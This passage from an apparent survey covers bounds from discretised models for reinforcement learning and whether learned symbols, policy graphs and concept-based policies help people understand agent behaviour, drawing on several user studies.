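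An ordinary grid follows only the center of each cell. Suppose s′ = 0.5s + a, the cells are one unit wide, and the action is 1.6. The center of [4, 5) is 4.5, which moves to 3.85, so the grid predicts [3, 4). But states in [4.8, 5) stay in [4, 5).

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud draw a box around the point that the center moves to and list every cell that overlaps the box. The box extends in each direction by

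L_s η + L_a μ

where L_s and L_a are Lipschitz constants, which limit how far the next state can shift for each unit of change in the state or the action. In the example, L_s = 0.5, η = 1 and μ = 0, so the box runs from 3.35 to 4.35 and overlaps both cells.

The list includes every cell that the system can enter, and possibly some that it never enters. The model and the system are therefore related by an alternating simulation. For every state in a cell and every abstract action allowed there, some real action always leads to one of the listed cells. The simulation is called "alternating" because the controller chooses an action and then any outcome on the list may occur. A controller that avoids a trap under every possible outcome in the model also avoids it in the real system. This preservation is only weak, so the real system may have such a controller even if the model has none.

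### Upper and lower bounds on the true values

Ordinary Q-learning needs a single reward and a distribution over next states, but this model has a range of rewards in each cell and a list of next cells without probabilities. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud therefore compute two tables, one for the best case and one for the worst:

Q_max(c, u) = r_max(c, u) + γ max_{c′} max_{u′} Q_max(c′, u′)
Q_min(c, u) = r_min(c, u) + γ min_{c′} max_{u′} Q_min(c′, u′)

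Here u is an interval of actions, r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards over all states in c and actions in u, and c′ ranges over the listed next cells. In both tables, the controller picks the best next action, but one table uses the most favorable next cell and the other uses the least favorable.

By the theorem, the true value lies between Q_min and Q_max for every state in the cell and every action in the interval. The proof is by induction. If the bounds hold before an update, they hold after it, because the real reward lies between r_min and r_max and the real next state lies in one of the listed cells.

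The argument for the upper bound also requires every action possible in the real system to be available in the model. The alternating simulation guarantees only the reverse, that every action available in the model is possible in the real system. An action is unavailable in the model if the box around its outcome extends beyond the state space, even when the real outcome would stay inside. If such an action is the best one, the true value could exceed Q_max.

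The gap between Q_max and Q_min depends on the choice of cells. Suppose the cart's reward is its position divided by 10, γ = 0.9, and the list of next cells is exact. With the twenty cells, each cell has one successor and the rewards within it vary by 0.1, so the two tables differ by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Halving the width of the cells halves the gap. If the only cells are the left and right halves, Q_max is computed as if the cart moves to the far right and stays there, and Q_min as if it stays at the far left. The gap is then 9.5, and no value exceeds 10.

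In general, the gap shrinks in proportion to the cell width if γL_s is less than 1. It can shrink more slowly if the dynamics push nearby states apart faster than discounting reduces the effect.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud also try to prove that the true values change smoothly with the state, using a lemma that the difference between actions at two states is at most a constant times the distance between the states. This lemma cannot be true in general, because the actions available in two states can differ by a fixed amount however close the states are. The induction above does not use the lemma.

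They tested the method on the uphill car and on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system. Finer cells narrowed the gap, and either table could control the systems. Each system has only two state variables, whereas Lunar Lander has six continuous variables and two yes-or-no ones. Dividing each continuous variable into ten intervals would give four million cells, compared with 16,384 in the learned model.

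### Where the guarantees stop

The bound for a learned model is an average over visited states, but a safety question usually concerns a particular state, such as the start of an episode. If episodes last 200 steps, the error at that state could be 200 times the average. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in value between two states in the same cell, but this bound is inversely proportional to how often each state occurs. In a continuous space, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, and the bound becomes infinite.

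If the environment changes, for example because the pole becomes heavier, the old losses no longer apply. A designer can check whether the latent MDP still fits by running the distilled policy again and recomputing the losses. If the equations are known, the designer can allow for a range of pole weights in advance by making the boxes larger, but larger boxes add possible next cells and widen the gap between the two tables.

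The boxes depend on correct Lipschitz constants. An engineer who estimates a constant by measuring the dynamics at a few thousand points may miss a steeper change between them. If the constant is too small, the list can omit a cell that the system enters, and then neither the controller nor the value bounds are reliable. Some systems have no such constant, including the reversing cart, whose motion jumps at position 9.

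A learned model can be used to check only properties that its labels express. In the pole task, one label records whether the angle is beyond 0.15 radians, so checking a threshold of 0.1 radians requires a new label and new training.

Some questions also involve the order of events, such as whether a robot visits the charger before the door. These need no labels beyond "at charger" and "at door", but the model checker has to add a memory of which events have happened. Marzari and colleagues warn that adding this memory can make the model exponentially larger.

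The bounds also require discounting. The probability that a pole ever falls counts late falls as much as early ones, so it corresponds to γ = 1. A model checker can compute this probability in the latent MDP, but the factor γ/(1 − γ) is infinite at γ = 1, so the theorem gives no limit on how far the result is from the true probability.

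## Whether the symbols help people understand the policy

Many researchers give readability as a reason for making a policy's states discrete. A model checker works equally well with a state called "near the door" and a state called 010011010, but people find the first easier to understand. Even a short list of states can be as obscure as the network it came from, and readers want different things from it.

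### Four things a reader may want

Suppose a delivery robot has a learned symbol that someone has labeled "near the door", and the policy brakes whenever the symbol is true. Braking slows the robot by 1 meter per second each second, so from speed v it needs v²/2 meters to stop. The symbol is actually true exactly when the robot would stop within a meter of the door if it braked immediately.

At 0.2 meters per second, the stopping distance is 2 centimeters and the label fits almost perfectly. At 2 meters per second, the stopping distance is 2 meters, so the symbol is true for a robot 2.5 meters from the door and approaching it, but false for one 0.8 meters away and leaving.

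An experimenter can test whether readers know what the symbol refers to by showing them new states and asking which ones belong to it. A reader who trusts the label will classify slow robots correctly but many fast ones wrongly.

A reader needs to know less to predict the robot's next action if a display shows the symbol's value, because they only have to remember that the robot brakes when the symbol is true. A good test of understanding uses situations that the explanation did not include, and hides the symbol's value if the reader won't see it in practice.

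To learn why the robot braked, the reader has to find out what would have kept it from braking. At 2.5 meters, a slower robot would have kept going. An experimenter can ask which change to the situation would alter the action, then make that change and run the policy to check the answer.

Someone who wants to change a policy's behavior needs to know what an edit will do, so the right test is whether people's edits produce the behavior they intended. For example, a person might see the robot 2.5 meters from the door, decide that it is not near, and make the "near" symbol false until the robot is within a meter. The robot would then hit the door at about 1.4 meters per second.

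### Plots and labels

Most papers on learned symbols support their claims of interpretability with a picture. GARA's plots, for example, show partition boundaries in sensible parts of a maze. Such plots are evidence of what the cells refer to, but the person judging them is usually an author who already knows the maze and the method. A floor plan also can't show a boundary that depends on speed unless the author draws it separately for several speeds.

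Labels are another common form of evidence. Ajith and Chamzas named an operator "pick2" themselves, while Pan and colleagues had a vision-language model describe regions from videos. A label is a hypothesis about a symbol's grounding, and researchers can test it by applying the label to new states and comparing the results with those of the symbol's own test. Pan and colleagues also measured how often a robot followed a preference chosen from such labels, which is evidence about changing behavior.

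Neither a plot nor a label shows that another person understands the policy, which takes a test with people.

### Tests of policy graphs

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) draws a policy as a graph with a written label on every node. The program uses a decision tree to cluster at most 500 recorded steps by state, action and value. It chooses the size of the graph by minimizing the sum of the error in the nodes' values, the uncertainty about the action in each node, and a penalty for each node. It then makes the labels by combining predicates that people wrote in advance, such as "high up on the left slope".

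The user study used the task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The trained policy rocks the car back and forth to build momentum, and stops accelerating once the car is high enough on the left slope. Paid online workers each saw one still frame, and all but one group also saw a graph. Workers with a graph had to find the node that matched the frame, and then all workers had to predict the next action. The comparison graphs came from the method of Topin and Veloso and from a 2016 clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues.

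| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract gives a larger contrast, 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses in each group. The advantage is still large when all responses are counted. It may come more from the written labels than from the choice of cells, because neither of the rival graphs had them. To separate the two effects, a study would have to put the same kind of label on every graph.

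The action scores may also overstate how much the graphs help people understand the policy. Workers learned the correct node before they predicted the action, so with a graph they mainly had to read the arrows leaving that node. Without a graph, they did far worse than random guessing among the car's three actions, which suggests that the obvious answer was wrong in the chosen frames.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) added a study in which students could ask "what if" questions about the policy. In the car task, confidence in understanding the agent rose for 21 of 44 participants, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 15. In a simple grid world, it rose for 15 of 51 and fell for 10. The abstract reports an increase for 68.2% of users, but the figure for the car task is only 48%. The study had no group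 without the tool, so it can't show that the explanations caused the changes.

People can also be confident without understanding the policy. Of the 31 people who began the grid-world task at the highest confidence level, only 55% correctly said how many steps the agent would take.

Two studies of robot teams compared people's answers to questions with their ratings of the explanations. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) recruited 116 people and summarized a search-and-rescue policy either as a chart of who does which task in what order or as an animation of the most likely run. Participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. They also rated the chart as more complete, but their other six ratings, including understanding and trust, did not differ significantly. The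 statistical test appears to treat each person's several answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the difference in correct answers, but that difference is large.

The later study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), tested abstract policy graphs directly. Twenty people each used, in turn, a set of side-by-side graphs, one for each robot, and a summary of the order in which the team completed its tasks. On average, they answered 3.1 of 6 questions correctly with the graphs and 4.25 with the summary. Again, only the rating for completeness differed significantly. A reader has to compare the separate graphs to see how the robots cooperate, and each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of the team's most likely sequence.

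In both studies, people performed better with one format without clearly feeling that they understood more, so preferences are weak evidence of understanding. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75.5% of participants preferred summaries written by a language model to demonstrations of the agent's behavior. An earlier version of the work, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), reports the more useful result that people identified an agent at least as well from the written summaries as from demonstrations.

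Prediction tests can be stricter than the one with the car. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a sample of an agent's decisions and then predicted its actions in states outside the sample. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Explanations from the paper's method raised the odds of a correct prediction about 14-fold compared with no explanation. They did not differ significantly from explanations by human experts, though this does not prove that the two are equally good.

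### Learning why

Boggess and colleagues also generated answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" Their program collects the abstract states in which the drone does so and those in which it doesn't, then finds a short logical formula that separates them. Without further guidance, the formula included whether a ground robot had detected a fire, which was irrelevant to the rescue but happened to separate the recorded states.

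The improved version is limited to the robots and facts that a person has marked as relevant. Participants in the 2022 study answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with these filtered explanations, compared with 2.3 with the unfiltered ones, and rated the filtered explanations higher on every measure. Part of the improvement therefore came from human knowledge of the task rather than from the policy.

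For teams whose members act on local information, the 2025 version also reports uncertainty, as in "task B may need to be completed" first. With these explanations, 21 participants did better on questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. In the "why not" questions, participants saw a failed task with an explanation, then predicted what would happen on a new map. The results show that people could apply the stated condition, but not that the policy responded to that condition.

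A more direct test is to have people diagnose an agent's mistake. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study design in which participants have to identify which features of the surroundings led an agent to do something unexpected or undesirable. A comparison group receives no explanation.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) shows how difficult it can be to work out what triggers an agent's behavior. Participants used either summary videos or a tool for requesting clips. After two videos, four of the five people in the summary group had guessed the trigger, compared with two of the eight who used the tool. The groups are too small to rank the methods. One participant complained that seeing more clips of the behavior "wouldn't help me because I need to refute", and this applies to explanations in general. For example,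 to discover that the symbol "near the door" depends on speed, a reader needs to see a robot that is close to the door and doesn't brake.

### Policies that act through named concepts

A designer can train a policy that has to use named concepts, instead of explaining a policy after it is trained. One network predicts which concepts are true from the state, and another chooses an action from those concepts alone. A person can then inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one before the policy acts.

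The best evidence on how people use such systems comes from classification, where one decision doesn't affect the next. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. In the first, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a model that classified 80% of them correctly. Their accuracy was 76% without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could edit them. Overall, the groups with help did not differ significantly from each other.

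The concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who could see the concepts but not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found benefits only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively interacted with the model. A concept that depends on speed would be hard to identify from a photograph.

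Someone also has to choose which concepts the policy may use. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats this choice as a problem of state abstraction. Two states are in the same cell if every chosen yes-or-no concept has the same value in both. The distance between two states is the largest difference in their action values, and the abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states in one cell. The best policy that uses only these concepts then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value, by a bound from Abel and colleagues.

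One example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, with a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3. The agent can stay or move to a neighbor. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay in the odd states and leave the even ones, which gives an average value of 9.5 with γ = 0.9. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by three", it has to act the same way in states 1, 2 and 4. It then leaves state 1 instead of staying and collecting its reward, and the average falls to 9.1. A person can understand both concepts equally well, but only the first separates the states that need different actions.

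The selection method, DRS, starts from a trained policy and a bank of candidate concepts. It samples states from the policy's runs and estimates the distances between them. A solver then picks a fixed number of concepts to minimize the distances between states that the concepts don't separate. The chosen concepts must separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the policy acts differently.

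Raman and colleagues prove that a version of this method finds the concepts with the smallest possible ε. That version has no 75% requirement and separates the most distant pairs first. They dropped the ordering rule in their experiments because the method performed better without it, so the proof does not cover the version they tested.

The experiments compared DRS with three other ways of choosing concepts: at random, by how much the concepts vary, and by a greedy rule based on action values. Each method could pick a quarter of the available concepts. With error-free detection, DRS did best in four of five tasks but poorly in Pong. It beat the next best method by 5% in a boxing game, 28% in a grid world, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing and 159% in pole balancing.

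In pole balancing, using only a few concepts can greatly reduce a policy's performance. The 12 candidate concepts were thresholds on position, angle and the two velocities. Policies with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. With three concepts, the score could reach 77 if the detectors were 95% accurate, but only 43 if they were 85% accurate.

To study corrections, Raman and colleagues had a program, rather than people, replace a random half of the detected concepts with their true values. After correction, the concepts from DRS led to scores higher than those from the best alternative set of concepts, by 40% in pole balancing, 87% in the grid world, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in boxing. In pole balancing, correcting half the concepts raised DRS's score by only 7% over its uncorrected score, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

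People would not always supply the true value, as in the example of the robot at the door. Even rare errors can be serious. Raman and colleagues prove that if each detector is wrong in just one badly chosen state, the two most different states can end up with the same description, which makes ε as large as possible.

Named inputs also do not make the whole policy readable. With three yes-or-no concepts, a person could list all eight combinations and the action for each. In Pong, there are 57 concepts (a quarter of the 228 candidates), and a neural network with two layers of 256 units turns them into actions. When the detectors are imperfect, they pass on raw scores instead of rounding to yes or no. A network could use the difference between a weak and a strong "yes" to carry extra information, such as the robot's speed. A reader would then see the same concepts lead to different actions,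 and the bound for yes-or-no cells would no longer apply.

### A readable plan with unreadable skills

In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to combine deep reinforcement learning with a symbolic planner that people can follow. They tested the method in the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character has to fetch a key and open a door. The best solution takes more than 200 basic moves.

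Lyu and colleagues supplied all the symbols by hand, defining six locations, a fact for holding the key, and rules for how moving changes them. They also wrote image-recognition code to find the character and objects on the screen. The planner arranged moves between locations into a sequence, and a separate deep Q-network learned each move. After about 1.5 million samples, the system had found a plan of seven subtasks that collected the key and opened the door. An earlier hierarchical method could not do so reliably even after 2.5 million samples.

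Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric", and their evidence for it is diagrams of the plan and charts of how often each subtask succeeds. They did not test interpretability with users. A reader can see what the symbols mean, because people defined them, and can predict the next subtask but not the next joystick movement.

The reason for the plan is less clear than it looks, because none of the printed rules states that the key opens the door. The planner fetches the key first because going to the door with the key earned more reward in training. Someone could change the route by editing the rules, but changing how the character climbs a ladder would require retraining a network.

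The networks also hide the causes of failure. The success rate of one subtask, going from a ladder to a spot beside a rotating skull, reached 90% and then fell to zero. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the instability of deep Q-learning, but the symbols don't show what went wrong. This matters less to a supervisor who only needs to know where the agent is going and which subtasks are unreliable than to an engineer, who must look inside the skill to fix the failure.

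### Symbols that match no human concept

People may have no words for the symbols a program discovers on its own. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this criticism of the state machines that Koul and colleagues extracted. People can see from these machines that a policy contains loops, for example, but the memory states and observations are hard to interpret.

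The method in *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) sorts positions in seven-by-seven Go into 64 clusters based on a trained network's internal features. A new policy then chooses its moves from the cluster number alone. Changing the number changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Because the policy is designed to use only this number, the number's influence is guaranteed, and the trials mainly show how often different clusters lead to different moves.

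The clusters differ greatly in importance. When Pravetz replaced the policy's moves in cluster C16 with random ones, its win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for C47, which occurs twice as often, lowered it only to 90.6%. An engineer can tell from this test that C16 matters, but not what its positions have in common in terms a player would use.

The clusters are too unstable to be worth learning as new concepts, though a person could try to learn them from examples, as Go players do with unfamiliar patterns. Repeating the clustering from other random starting points gave groupings with an agreement of only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so C16 might have no counterpart in another run. Restricting the policy to a list of concepts that people already know avoids this problem, but the policy then can't use distinctions missing from the list.

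### Names that do not fit

Giving a symbol a familiar name can mislead readers more than giving it a number, because they see no reason to check how the symbol is grounded. In *SDRL*, "picked the key" can mean that the rectangle around the character overlaps the rectangle around the key. This works in the game, but it is not what people mean by picking something up.

CAPS allows mismatches by design, because it adds a predicate to a node's label if the predicate holds in more than a set share of the node's states. Suppose the share is 80%, and 90% of the recorded states in the robot's braking cell show a slow robot within a meter of the door. The cell then gets the label "near the door", although the label is wrong when the robot brakes from farther away at high speed, which is also when a wrong prediction would be most dangerous.

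McCalmon and colleagues chose this rule because a stricter one often produces no explanation. Hayes and Shah's earlier method requires a predicate to hold in every state of the cell, and it produced no explanation for one cell in pole balancing. CAPS described the same cell as having a standing pole and a cart that is "either moving left or right" and "either on the left or in the middle". This description is true but rules out very little. A better label for the robot would be "can stop near the door". A program could also show how often a label is wrong and give examples of the exceptions.

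### Models too coarse to be true

A small graph can be easy to read because it leaves out differences that matter. In the CAPS graph for the underpowered car, the node for the bottom of the valley gives probabilities for accelerating left, accelerating right and not accelerating. A reader can't tell whether the network chooses at random there or responds to differences between the states grouped into that node. Fidelity scores don't settle this, because they don't show why the graph and the network disagree.

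CAPS lets the reader move down the decision tree to split a node into smaller ones, which can reveal such a difference. But finer graphs soon become hard to read. In the largest tasks of the 2025 study by Boggess and colleagues, the separate policy graphs had 265 to 1,274 nodes in total, while the diagrams of task order had 7 to 20.

Each of those diagrams describes only one episode. In the largest search-and-rescue problem, which had nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. The study's display showed the three most frequent plans, which for that problem would have covered three of the 100 episodes.
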